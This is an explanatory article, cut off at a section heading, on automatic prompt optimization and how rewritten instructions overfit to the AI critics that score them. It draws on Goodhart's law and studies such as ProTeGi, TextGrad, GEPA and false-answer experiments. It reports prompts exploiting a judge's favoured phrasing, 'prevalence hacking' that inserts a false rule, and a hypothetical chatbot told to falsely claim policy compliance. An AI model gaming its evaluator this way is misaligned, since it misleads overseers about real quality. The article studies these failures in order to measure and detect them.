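# How AI-written instructions overfit to the AI critics that refine them

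## How an AI critic refines instructions, and where Goodhart's law enters

Automatic prompt optimization is a family of methods in which one AI model improves the instructions that another follows. Both are large language models, programs that read and write text. The instructions, called prompts, are ordinary prose, from a line to several pages long, that sets out the task, the rules and the form an answer should take. People first wrote prompts by hand and improved them by trial and error. In the early 2020s researchers began to publish programs that automate the testing and rewriting, and the technique has since become a product. Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* (2026), for instance, describes a tool that evaluates how an AI agent behaves and then generates better instructions for it.

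A program that refines instructions has to tell a better prompt from a worse one. For arithmetic, it can count right answers. No answer key can show whether a reply to an annoyed customer was helpful, so developers often have another model judge this. The *target model* follows the instructions, the *critic* scores its outputs or comments on them, and the *optimizer* uses that feedback to rewrite the instructions. (Names vary between papers, and one model often plays two of these roles.) The critic is an imperfect substitute for the people whose opinion counts. Its flaws matter more in a rewriting loop than in a one-off test, because the loop searches for whatever text the critic scores highly.

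### One round of the loop

An online shop's support chatbot might start with a one-line instruction, "Answer politely and follow the returns policy." A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked six weeks ago and asks for a refund. The target model apologises and refuses because the policy closes returns after thirty days. The critic judges replies using a rubric, a list of criteria, which here includes being correct and useful. It gives this reply 3 out of 10 and comments that the thirty-day limit covers changes of mind, not damage, and that the reply gives the customer no next step.

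The optimizer now receives the old prompt, the exchange and the comment, and writes a new prompt with an added rule to ask for a photo of damaged goods, then offer a replacement or a refund whatever the date. A written criticism that guides a rewrite like this is called a *textual gradient*. The term comes from neural network training, where a gradient is a list of numbers showing how to change the network's weights, which are its internal settings. Here only the text changes.

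Some systems then adopt the new prompt at once. Others write several candidates, try each on a set of test messages and keep the best one if it beats the old prompt. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the first policy naive selection and the second validated selection. They also doubt that written criticism works much like a gradient, in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*. Suppose the shop uses validated selection with twenty customer messages. The critic scores each prompt's replies, the program averages the scores, and the prompt with the highest average becomes the starting point for the next round.

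So far the critic has been right. But suppose it also gives an extra point to replies that open by restating the customer's feelings, which the shop's customers don't care about. This quirk can enter the prompt through the critic's comments, if it says a reply "fails to acknowledge frustration" and the optimizer adds a rule about it. It can also enter through scores alone. If one candidate prompt happens to contain a phrase that makes the target model more effusive, its replies score a little higher and the program keeps it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about optimization in general. By keeping whatever scores well, an optimizer can concentrate on an evaluator's weakness without any information about that weakness.

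### ProTeGi, TextGrad and GEPA

The vocabulary of textual gradients comes from *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023). Its method, ProTeGi, starts with a prompt for a classification task and a set of human-labelled examples. It runs the prompt on a batch of 64 examples and collects the mistakes. It then shows a language model four mistakes at a time and asks for four reasons why the prompt could have got them wrong. Each reason is a textual gradient. For each one, ProTeGi gives the model the prompt, the mistakes and the reason, and asks for an improved prompt. It then asks for two paraphrases of every new prompt, in case a similar wording works better.

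This generates too many candidates to test in full. ProTeGi keeps a random eight per parent prompt and divides a limited number of tests among them with a bandit algorithm, which gives more tests to candidates that have done well so far or have had few tests. The best four go on to the next step. Keeping several prompts at each step is called beam search. On detecting jailbreaks (attempts to talk an AI system out of its own rules), it scored 0.85, compared with 0.82 for a greedy search, which keeps only one prompt at each step.

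Across four tasks, ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by 15.3% on average. Scores on test data peaked after about three steps, which Pryzant and colleagues took as a sign that the process either overfits its training examples or gets stuck. One of their examples shows how overfitting can happen. With a starting prompt for detecting jailbreak attacks, the model missed a message that asked for common child grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. The written criticism was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks. The rewritten prompt was for detecting messages related to child grooming, so the topic of one example had replaced the original task.

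A year later, *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to systems with several components. Training a neural network passes a correction backwards from the final error through each layer, and TextGrad does the equivalent with written criticism. In the simplest case, the target model answers a question using a prompt, and a critic evaluates the answer. TextGrad has a model describe how the answer should change in light of the evaluation, then use that criticism to describe how the prompt should change to improve the answer. Finally, it has the model rewrite the prompt to incorporate the criticisms. In a longer pipeline, TextGrad collects the criticism for each component from every later component that used its output, and joins the comments before the rewrite.

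In the prompt experiments, GPT-4o wrote feedback on prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5. Each run took twelve rounds of three examples, and the program kept a new prompt only if it did better on a validation set, a batch of examples set aside for choosing between versions. On an object-counting task, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. The starting prompt told the model to think step by step and give its answer in a fixed format. The final one told it to list each item with its quantity, add up the list, check that each item was relevant and double-check the total. These additions are sensible and anyone can read them, which is an advantage of changing text over changing weights.

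ProTeGi and TextGrad are now outdated, as are the models they ran on. *GEPA* (Genetic-Pareto; Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is more recent and is still a standard point of comparison. It divides the available examples into one set for feedback and another for selection.

1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool of candidates and runs it on a small batch from the feedback set. It records the trace, meaning the whole course of the attempt, including the model's reasoning and any use of tools.
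2. A feedback function returns a score and, where it can, an explanation, such as a compiler's error message or the rubric items that the answer failed.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the trace, the score and the explanation, works out what went wrong, and writes a new prompt.
4. The new prompt runs on the same small batch. If its score improves, it joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on every example in the selection set.

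The Pareto part concerns which prompt to pick in step 1. Always picking the prompt with the best average tends to get the search stuck, because every later prompt descends from one early success. GEPA instead records which prompts did best on each selection example. A prompt that leads on at least one example stays eligible, unless another prompt does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. Its chance of being the next parent grows with the number of examples on which it leads. In the shop, a prompt that handles damaged goods better than any other would stay eligible even if it did badly on delivery questions. With the rest of the system unchanged, Agrawal and colleagues found an average improvement of 12.4 points across four tasks with this rule, against 6.1 for always taking the best prompt and 5.1 for beam search. However, GEPA still chooses the final prompt by a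 single number, its average score on the selection set.

In most of these experiments, the AI critic wrote comments, but scores on labelled data determined which rewrites were kept. That is a considerable safeguard, and newer methods do without it when no labels are available. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) needs only a starting prompt and criteria in plain language. One model compares the outputs of two prompts, picks the set that better meets the criteria and explains why. A second model then rewrites the prompt that was not picked, so both the comments and the choice between prompts come from AI judgement.

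### Goodhart's law, applied to instructions

Goodhart's law is usually summarized as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower claim in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when someone tries to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its connection with the goal. In the shop, the goal is good service and the proxy is the critic's score.

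*Regressional Goodhart* is the most basic variant. If the score equals the goal plus some random error, a very high score probably reflects both a good prompt and a favourable error. When eight support prompts are compared, the winner is likely to be better than average, but it was also likely tested on customer messages that happened to suit it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact measure.

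*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimization leads to cases so unusual that the measure no longer tracks the goal. Among ordinary support replies, those with an apology may well please customers more, in which case a critic that rewards apologies is broadly right. But a prompt that demands an apology in every sentence produces replies unlike any for which that was true. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, describes the danger as optimizing so hard that one leaves the realm of the typical. The measure can stop tracking the goal abruptly, which makes extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart.

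In *causal Goodhart*, the proxy is correlated with the goal for some underlying reason, and the optimizer raises the proxy in a way that bypasses that reason. Good support replies tend to quote the order number because the writer has looked up the order. An optimizer that detects this pattern can add a rule to quote the order number in every reply, and the target model will copy it from the customer's message without looking anything up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from training weights. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model may learn to reward length, and optimizing against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

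*Adversarial Goodhart* requires another party with its own aims. If the shop paid an outside contractor for every point gained on the critic's scale, the contractor could write an instruction that makes the chatbot end each reply by stating that it has followed company policy in full, expecting the critic to accept the statement as true. The cracked-kettle example needs no adversary. The other variants are enough to spoil a prompt even when every model in the loop does what its developer asked.

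Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, gives a way to recognise the causal variant, which appears when one acts to raise the score but not when one only picks high-scoring cases from those that already exist. A program that paraphrases a prompt without using the critic's comments and keeps the highest-scoring version is only picking. An optimizer that adds the content requested in the critic's comments is acting to raise the score, and it can raise the scores of all its candidates at once. Systems like GEPA do both, though the effect of picking is easier to calculate.

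### How much of a winning score is real

In this example, the optimizer writes eight candidate prompts and the critic scores each one. The score is the sum of three parts. *Quality* is how good the prompt really is. *Bias* is how well its replies happen to suit the critic's particular tastes. *Noise* is chance variation in the test, mainly from which customer messages came up. Each part is measured in points above or below the average candidate. The three parts vary independently and follow normal distributions (bell curves), with standard deviations of 2 for quality, 2 for bias and 1 for noise. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in a real system.

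Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and a standard deviation of 3. The highest of eight random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.424 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt should score about 3 × 1.424 = 4.27 points above the average candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a more general version of this calculation, in which the factor is 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen.

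The best estimate is that quality makes up 4/9 of that total, bias another 4/9 and noise 1/9, which are their shares of the variance. When a total is the sum of independent normal parts, the best estimate of each part, given the total, is the total multiplied by that part's share of the variance.

| Part of the score | Standard deviation | Share of variance | Expected part of the winner's 4.27 points | On new messages, same critic |
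|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 | 4/9 | 1.90 | remains |
| Critic bias | 2 | 4/9 | 1.90 | remains |
| Sampling noise | 1 | 1/9 | 0.47 | disappears on average |

Less than half of the apparent gain is real. The prompt is still 1.90 points better than the average candidate, so under these assumptions the selection was worth doing. Searching sixteen candidates would raise the winner's real quality to about 2.36 points, but its score would rise faster, to about 5.3, widening the gap between the two from 2.4 to 2.9.

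In this example, halving the critic's bias helps more than testing on more messages. If the shop tests each prompt on sixteen times as many messages, the noise shrinks to a quarter of its former size, and the winner's expected quality rises from 1.90 to about 2.0. If the shop instead finds a critic with half the bias, expected quality rises to 2.32 but the winning score falls to 3.49, so a developer who watched only the scores would conclude that the better critic had made things worse.

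In this calculation, bias means scoring error that differs between candidate prompts. A critic that gives every reply two points too many still ranks the prompts exactly as a perfect judge would, so the choice between them doesn't change. Wahi uses this case to show that a miscalibrated score need not lead to a bad outcome.

The bell curve is an optimistic assumption. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same basic model, a measure equal to the goal plus a discrepancy, and finds only a weak Goodhart effect when the discrepancy is normally distributed. The effect becomes strong when very large discrepancies are common enough (when the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), so that among the top scores, a higher score goes with *lower* true value. An AI critic with rare but very large scoring errors would be closer to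 that case, and further searching would then make the selected instructions worse.

In a small worked example from Wahi, a system has five possible outputs with fixed true values, and the scoring rule badly overrates the output that is already the most common. Wahi models prompt optimization as a deliberately restricted way of shifting the outputs' probabilities. True value falls from 0.31 out of 1 to about 0.04, while the score ends at 0.87. The restriction doesn't prevent this because the flaw is so close to the starting point. The numbers are invented, as with the eight prompts, but the example shows that changing a few lines of text isn't safe just because the change is small.

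The calculation also leaves out the critic's written comments. It treats the candidates' biases as random scatter around an average of zero. If the critic's comments ask for more empathy and the optimizer adds it to all eight prompts, the average is no longer zero. Comparing the candidates with each other would not reveal this shift, because they all have the same padding.

### New inputs expose noise, and a different judge exposes bias

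The 0.47 points of noise correspond to *sample overfitting*, where the gain disappears on new inputs because the instructions fit the examples in the loop. The 1.90 points of bias correspond to *critic overfitting*, where the instructions fit the critic's preferences, so the gain disappears under another judge. A prompt can have both problems, and fixing one does little to fix the other.

Hu and Tang measured sample overfitting almost in isolation, because their tasks have answer keys and no AI critic's taste affects the score. In their main experiment, small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, four candidates at a time, and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test items. With 16 items in the set, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 items not used in the selection. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to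 5 points. In their exploratory runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but most later rewrites did harm. Such a loop can still keep recording progress for a long time, because it accepts only rewrites that score higher on the test set, whether they are better or just lucky.

The same happened with GEPA. On a question-sorting task with 16 selection items, the improvement in its selection score was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On a task that sorts bank customers' queries, the selection score rose by 18.8 points for a real gain of 1.2. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this is not an objection to them. Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a change, but over whole runs these did not beat keeping whatever scored best. They removed the average overstatement by scoring the first and current instructions on 64 items that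 the loop had never used for selection, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

When an AI judge does the scoring, testing a prompt on new items is not enough to rule out overfitting. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports a careful test of a prompt for an agent that researches questions and cites sources. The prompt was optimized using 24 validation tasks, then tested on 500 tasks with new topics, where the score rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The gain was smaller than on the validation tasks, which the study attributes to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge. That explanation seems right but incomplete, because the test used the same reward as the search. New topics could remove the effect of luck on the 24 tasks, but any quirk of the judge that the prompt had learned to satisfy would still raise its score on all 500. The gain of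 0.079 is therefore good evidence that the prompt did not merely overfit to the validation tasks, but it is little help in determining whether the prompt overfit to the judge.

Suppose the same critic rescores the shop's winning prompt on a thousand new messages. Its expected score is 3.80 points above the average candidate's, with 1.90 points from quality and 1.90 from bias. More messages would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves a related result for decisions that rest on statistical models. It constructs a case in which the model is accurate on past data, the data come from randomized treatment and the analysts split their sample properly, yet the recommended treatment achieves none of the predicted benefit. The model is wrong in exactly the region where its recommendation falls, and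 past data contain too few cases from that region to reveal the error.

Only a judge with different errors can expose the bias. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends optimizing with one proxy, then estimating the result's true value with a second proxy whose error is independent of the first. A person, or another model that never influences the rewriting, can serve as this *held-out judge*. If its preferences are unrelated to the critic's, it should rate the winner at 1.90 points on new messages, and the drop from 3.80 is due to overfitting to the critic. Wahi therefore asks that a study state which kind of independence it supplies, new inputs or a new evaluator. Neither substitutes for the other, because a second judge that sees only the original twenty messages may well give high scores to the same lucky cases.

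All of this assumes that the critic stays fixed while the prompt changes. Developers who see a prompt exploiting the critic will naturally repair the critic and run the loop again, and the next prompt adapts to the repaired version. Wahi distinguishes this *co-adaptation* from adaptation to a fixed evaluator, because a defence against one may fail against the other. Adaptation to a fixed evaluator is already a problem in practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a production system whose pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% after the prompt picked up the judge's favoured phrasing.

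Judges that are independent of each other are also hard to find. A held-out judge that shared half of the critic's bias would put the shop's winning prompt at 2.85 points, almost a point too high, and the error couldn't be detected from that number alone.

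## Prompts trained on wrong answers: what written feedback changes

Melcer and colleagues deliberately gave the refinement loop false answers, and the resulting prompts were usually about as good as those trained on true answers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that written criticism acts on a prompt as a gradient acts on a neural network's weights. A network trained on wrong labels learns wrong answers because every label directly affects the weights. If criticism worked the same way, each of the critic's mistakes would affect the instructions.

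### The gradient hypothesis

The idea under test, which they call the gradient hypothesis, is that feedback from a language model behaves like a gradient and obeys the chain rule. The chain rule is the piece of calculus that carries an error backwards through a network. If a prompt θ affects an answer y, and the answer affects a loss L (a measure of how bad the answer is), then

dL/dθ = dL/dy × dy/dθ

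The stages of TextGrad correspond to parts of this formula. The loss is a text, either a critic's evaluation or a simple template containing the question, the target model's answer and the correct answer. Advice on how to change the answer takes the place of dL/dy, advice on how to change the prompt takes the place of dL/dθ, and rewriting the prompt takes the place of a small step that reduces the loss.

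The correspondence between gradients and written feedback is loose in places. Written feedback has no equivalent of a gradient step's size, and several comments are pasted into one text rather than added together as gradients are. The hypothesis still predicts that skipping the two rounds of advice will make the prompts worse, that long training on a few examples will overfit the prompts, and that wrong answers in the loss will do serious damage.

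### A loop fed with false answers

Melcer and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout, on three sets of problems. GPQA Diamond contains 198 expert-level science questions. In Web of Lies, characters accuse each other of lying, and the model has to decide whether each of three people tells the truth, with "unknown" as a possible answer. Multistep Arithmetic uses made-up mathematical operators. Each run started from a bare instruction such as "Answer the given multiple choice question" and went once through 30 training questions, three at a time. They ran each configuration 30 times with naive selection, which adopts every rewrite, and five times with validated selection, which tests three candidates per batch on 50 further questions.

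In the false-answer runs, the program replaced every correct answer in the loss. It used the next option on the list for GPQA, a random answer for Web of Lies, and the correct result plus a random number between −10 and 10 for arithmetic. In other runs the loss contained no answer, so the model had to base its criticism on the question and the output alone.

False answers caused no significant loss of accuracy in any of the twelve comparisons with true ones. The three naive comparisons that used the full chain of steps all leaned slightly towards a loss, with p-values between 0.23 and 0.26, but even together they are weak evidence. Missing answers clearly reduced accuracy on Web of Lies under naive selection, but not on the other two datasets.

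The other predictions mostly failed too. Asking for a new prompt in one step, straight from the loss, worked about as well as the chain of steps in every case except naive runs on Web of Lies. After Melcer and colleagues went through the same 30 questions ten times, accuracy on them was about the same as after the first pass, so there was no sign of the overfitting that a real gradient would produce. Repeated training on false answers also didn't teach the target model to give those answers.

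Feedback did help on some tasks, however. Having a model only rephrase the prompt produced no detectable improvement. Having it improve the prompt without seeing any examples helped on GPQA and arithmetic, but prompts built on feedback did better still on arithmetic and, in naive runs, beat it on Web of Lies.

### How far five runs can be trusted

A test that finds no loss is informative only if it could have detected one. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. For a large effect (averages that differ by 0.8 standard deviations), the power was 0.79 for each naive comparison of true and false answers but 0.12 for each validated one. Ten results can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, and only the three most extreme splits count as significant at the study's threshold.

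Melcer and colleagues also report a 0.96 chance of detecting at least one large effect among the four comparisons on a dataset. The naive runs alone would give about 0.956, so the validated runs add very little. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that false answers do no *large* harm in a loop that accepts every rewrite. But it could easily have missed even a large effect in loops that select among candidates, as GEPA and many other systems do.

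The validated runs were also a milder test of the loop than they sound, because only the training answers were false. The 50 validation answers stayed correct, so the loop still checked each candidate against correct answers. In a further exploratory comparison, Melcer and colleagues falsified the validation answers too. This lowered accuracy on Multistep Arithmetic, with a p-value of 0.0238 against a threshold of 0.025. However, the study made twelve such comparisons, and if none had a real effect, the chance of at least one result that extreme would be roughly one in four. The finding is still plausible, because a competent model will rarely produce an arithmetic answer that someone has shifted at random. Every candidate therefore scores close to zero, and the loop has almost no basis for choosing between them.

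### When the critic's prompt is optimized as well

Most of these runs had no critic, because a template stated the answer. In another set of runs, a critic judged the target model's outputs without seeing the answer key. One version of the critic labelled outputs right or wrong, and the other scored them from 0 to 100. The key served only to grade the critic, and a second optimization loop rewrote the critic's prompt to make its judgements more accurate. The true answers could therefore influence the target model's instructions only indirectly, through the critic's prompt.

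False answers again caused no significant loss in any of twelve comparisons, although one on GPQA came fairly close to significance (p = 0.026, against a threshold of 0.0125). On Web of Lies, naive runs with the scoring critic produced worse prompts than naive runs with the answer key. Validated runs with this critic did much better than naive ones. They may also have done better than validated runs with the answer key, but that difference just missed significance.

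Validation could have helped by rejecting rewrites that made the prompt worse or by giving the loop more attempts at a good one. To separate these effects, Melcer and colleagues did 40 new naive runs on Web of Lies and 15 validated runs for each number of candidates from one to five. Validation had no detectable benefit with one candidate, where it can only reject, but a clear benefit with five (p = 0.0014). Most of the gain in this setting therefore seems to come from the extra attempts.

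*SAGE* (2026), a later paper on prompt optimization, overstates the findings in summarising the study as having traced the gains to exploration and validated selection. None of the 24 comparisons in the main experiment showed a significant advantage for validation, and the clear cases all involve one dataset and one type of critic.

*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) gives better support for the general idea because it removes written feedback altogether. Chen's program shows a model some randomly chosen examples, asks for a prompt, tests it, and keeps the best one so far. With GPT-4.1-mini, it matched GEPA's average accuracy over six tasks using fewer than half as many test calls. But there were large differences on individual tasks. GEPA was 6 points better on HotpotQA, which requires several steps of retrieval, and also led on one set of mathematics problems, while the simpler program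 was better at following precise instructions. The comparison used only one run per task, but it suggests that much of the improvement that looks like learning from criticism comes from trying many prompts and keeping a good one.

### General advice, and one false rule

Melcer and colleagues think false answers do little harm because the loop mostly adds advice about format and method. A typical rewrite tells the target model to reason step by step, to keep its answer within the length limit, or not to give up and answer "unknown". It rarely includes a lesson from a particular question. If the program marks a correct sum as wrong, the optimizer may well add an instruction to check each operation, which is decent advice either way. This may also explain the result for missing answers on Web of Lies. Even a random answer is usually definite, so the optimizer can still learn from it that the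 model shouldn't answer "unknown", which it can't learn from a missing answer.

One of the best prompts for Web of Lies came from a validated run with the scoring critic. Melcer and colleagues tested its eight sections by removing each one and by using each one alone. The third section, which mattered most, was an instruction to the target model never to accept "unknown" prematurely, because the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". That claim is false, since some people in these puzzles are impossible to classify, though "unknown" is usually wrong when the model gives it as an answer.

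The rule began with an error by the critic. The target model had answered "unknown" to all three puzzles in one batch. For one puzzle, the critic asserted that all three people told the truth, when the status of one person could not be determined. The next step, finding what the three failures had in common, produced the diagnosis that the target model gave up too easily on puzzles that always have an answer. The step after that produced a recommendation to say so in the prompt. The first version of the rule was fairly mild and warned the model to "avoid concluding 'unknown' prematurely". Two rewrites later, the rule was stricter and in capital letters.

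Melcer and colleagues call this *prevalence hacking*, because the rule gains accuracy on the common answers by almost forbidding a rare one. Loops that used the real answer key could not produce a rule that "unknown" was never right, so their instructions were gentler and more truthful, such as trying several approaches first. The target model often followed these instructions only partly, gave up early and scored lower.

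Neither of the checks from the previous section would expose this rule, because it did raise accuracy on new puzzles scored with the true answer key. But that gain depends on "unknown" being rare, and the rule would lower accuracy on a set of puzzles where half the people were impossible to classify. A critic's error can therefore enter the instructions and raise the true score even though the resulting prompt misdescribes the task.

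Optimization loops sometimes write down lessons from single cases instead of harmless general advice. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA optimized the prompt of an agent that works in a computer terminal, and it added named lessons for individual tasks, with details apparently copied from those tasks. A false answer might do more damage in such a prompt than in one that only says to think carefully.

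General advice can also make results worse. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) compares about 2,100 pairs of consecutive prompts from the optimization framework DSPy. On mathematics problems, revisions that inserted phrases such as "make sure to" or "do not" did about 10 percentage points worse than other revisions, after adjusting for the state of the earlier prompt. Instructions for the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with a gain of about 6 points on tasks that require following a sequence. These are only associations, since optimizers tend to add such phrases when a prompt is already performing poorly. The mathematics result also comes mostly from one dataset, and the models already solved nearly all of the problems in this category, so scores had much more room to fall than to rise.

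### Feedback on correct answers, and too much on hard ones

Even if the truth of the answers matters little, later experiments show that the content of feedback matters. In *Control-Data Flow Separation* (2026), giving the optimizer comments on each example instead of one overall score raised accuracy on an insurance underwriting task from 37.8% to 51.1%. But more text isn't always better. In *MoMHa* (2026), adding written summaries to the scores lowered the best accuracy on a classification task from 41.0% to 34.9%, probably because the summaries hid which of several model calls had failed. Adding full records of each attempt instead raised it to 57.0%.

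*STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether it matters which examples the feedback comes from. One demonstration started with a prompt that was 74.1% accurate. Updating it with feedback on a question the target model had got wrong raised accuracy to 88.9%, while using feedback on a question the model had got right lowered it to 38.5%. The wording of the request for feedback helps explain the drop. It asks the critic to be "very creative, critical, and intelligent" about how to improve the prompt, and doesn't offer the option of leaving the prompt alone. A critic with nothing to correct can still produce criticism, probably about style.

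Concentrating on failures can also make prompts too long and too specific. In the same demonstration, accuracy peaked at 88.9%, then fell to 73.2% after twelve rounds, when the prompt was more than 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long. An overgrown prompt from another run, meant for general yes/no questions, defines "project" and lists television specials and spinoffs. It also includes an instruction to check the conclusion against a known correct answer, which the target model doesn't have.

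Xu and colleagues' method, STEVE, takes feedback only from failures and tests each candidate prompt on 20 of the questions that the original prompt answered correctly. It multiplies the loss on these questions by a penalty that starts at 1.5 and rises each round, and the gain on hard questions has to exceed the result. The table gives accuracy in percent, with GPT-3.5 as the target model and GPT-4o as critic and optimizer.

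| Source of the feedback | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Yes/no questions (StrategyQA) | Object counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting prompt) | 76.3 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Correct answers only | 76.5 | 86.8 | 76.1 |
| All answers | 82.5 | 90.1 | 87.1 |
| Failures only, without the check | 84.1 | 91.5 | 92.2 |
| Failures only, with the check (STEVE) | 86.2 | 93.2 | 95.7 |

Correct answers do much less harm here than in the demonstration, about two points on two of the tasks and none on the third. Prompts refined on failures alone also scored well above the starting prompt, probably because Xu and colleagues chose the final version using separate validation questions and did not have to keep the last one. Each test set has only 100 questions, so small differences mean little. On object counting, accuracy was 92.0% when the check used 5 questions, 95.7% with 20 and 91.0% with 40, which looks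 more like noise than a real optimum. The ordering in the table is consistent, though, and STEVE also beat TextGrad on four newer tests with GPT-5.4 models, by 8 and 10 points on the two hardest and by half a point or less on the others.

These results are in some tension with those of Melcer and colleagues. When the loss uses false answers, the program treats the target model's correct outputs as failures, so the optimizer receives a lot of criticism of correct work. If Xu and colleagues are right, that should be harmful. But Melcer and colleagues started with a one-line instruction that almost any sensible advice could improve, whereas Xu and colleagues started with a prompt that already asked for step-by-step reasoning and so had more room to get worse. The target models also differ, and bad instructions may harm GPT-3.5 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

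### Several criteria in one comment

A real critic usually has more than one criterion. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) studied a target model that graded news summaries for fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. They compared its scores with human experts' scores using a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no agreement. In some versions of the loop, the feedback was separate for each criterion, while in others a single comment covered all four.

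Combining them made the feedback vaguer, which Darshan and Divekar call *gradient dilution*. Another model rated how closely each comment focused on its criterion, and the average fell from 9.0 out of 10 to 3.7. The optimizer's rewrites still scored between 7.8 and 8.8 out of 10 for implementing the feedback, whether it was specific or generic.

Darshan and Divekar found a separate problem, *instruction interference*, once the prompt was in use. They took the best instruction for each criterion from loops that had worked on that criterion alone, and put all four into one prompt. Agreement with the experts was 0.305 when each criterion had its own prompt, but 0.220 with the combined prompt, which was worse than the 0.284 from simply asking for a rating from 1 to 5. They suspect the instructions' uneven lengths caused the drop. The fluency instruction had grown to about 800 tokens while the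 relevance instruction still had about four, and the longer text may have drawn most of the target model's attention.

Interference persisted under all six methods tested for choosing the instructions. The practical importance of dilution is less certain. With the small Qwen model as grader, optimization failed to beat the starting prompt in six of ten settings, but with newer DeepSeek models every version of the loop improved on it. Combined feedback was still only half as specific as separate feedback with the DeepSeek models, yet two versions that differed only in whether they combined feedback both gained 0.039. Each of these averages comes from three runs.

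### Which of a critic's errors reach the prompt

Suppose the critic in the online shop makes two kinds of mistake. It misreads the returns policy in one conversation and a delivery date in another, and it always recommends that replies open by restating the customer's feelings. The misreadings have nothing in common, so an optimizer looking for a pattern across several conversations will find no rule that covers them. It may instead add a general instruction, such as checking the policy before replying. The recommendation to restate feelings appears in every batch and fits easily into one sentence.

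Most of the false answers in the main experiment followed no pattern, so the experiment is less reassuring about AI critics than it first appears. But the false claim that every puzzle has a definite answer fit a pattern, because all three outputs in the batch had the answer "unknown", and that claim was added directly to the prompt.

A prompt optimizer doesn't always pick up a consistent pattern in wrong answers. The false GPQA answers were always the option after the correct one, yet even after ten passes through the questions, the loop had not taught the target model to follow this rule. "Pick the option after the right one" is absurd advice, so an optimizer is unlikely to propose it. But a critic's preference for empathy, length or caution sounds like good advice, and an optimizer would readily adopt it, especially if optimizers follow feedback as faithfully as Darshan and Divekar found.

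Critics do make persistent errors of this kind. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) describes a method in which an AI judge compares the outputs of two prompts and picks a winner. On some tasks, such as one about geometric shapes, the judge repeatedly failed to pick the more accurate prompt, though it was more reliable on others. Using a stronger judge reduced these errors.

Errors on individual cases can matter too. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) reports experiments in which unhelpful examples and failures blamed on the wrong cause spread through the optimization and made the results worse. In a batch of three, a coincidence can easily look like a pattern, and a system that records a lesson for each task can learn the wrong one from a single error. Scattered errors therefore probably tend to cancel out while consistent preferences accumulate, though this isn't certain. Melcer and colleagues varied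 whether the answers were true, not what the critic liked, so their experiment can't show whether preferences accumulate.

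## A lenient and a strict critic produce different legal instructions

In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how a critic's preferences affect a prompt by changing only the critic. Using Swiss law exams, they refined the same starting prompt with a critic that tends to give high scores and with one that tends to give low scores. The two critics led to noticeably different instructions.

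The questions come from *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 340 exams from the University of Zurich with reference answers by law professors. In one question, two Swiss residents and a French resident sign a contract that sends disputes either to arbitration in Switzerland or to French courts. The student has to decide whether the Swiss statute on international cases governs that clause if one of the Swiss parties starts arbitration against the other. According to the reference answer, it doesn't, because this depends on where the parties to the proceedings live. One AI answer relied on the wrong article and concluded that the statute applied, and an AI judge gave it 0.2 out of 1. The judge criticized the answer for omissions, such as the parties' residence, and for irrelevant material, such as a digression on another article.

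### The refinement loop

The target models were Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights, and all are now well behind the best models. Qwen3-32B also served as the lenient critic, and DeepSeek-V3 was the strict one. Both critics used LEXam's grading prompt unchanged. Each target model acted as its own optimizer, so the two loops for each target differed only in the critic.

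The loop was a version of ProTeGi and ran for six rounds, starting from LEXam's own prompt, which resembles the advice that law students receive. In each round, the target model answered 60 questions, one per course, four times each. ProTeGi normally collects wrong answers, but a legal essay is rarely just right or wrong, so the program collected answers that scored lower than the starting prompt's had on the same question. The optimizer identified what had gone wrong and edited the prompt. The critic then scored the candidate prompts on 240 other questions, and only the one with the highest average went on to the next round. The final scores come from 2,541 questions that the loop had never used.

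### Every prompt also improved under the other critic

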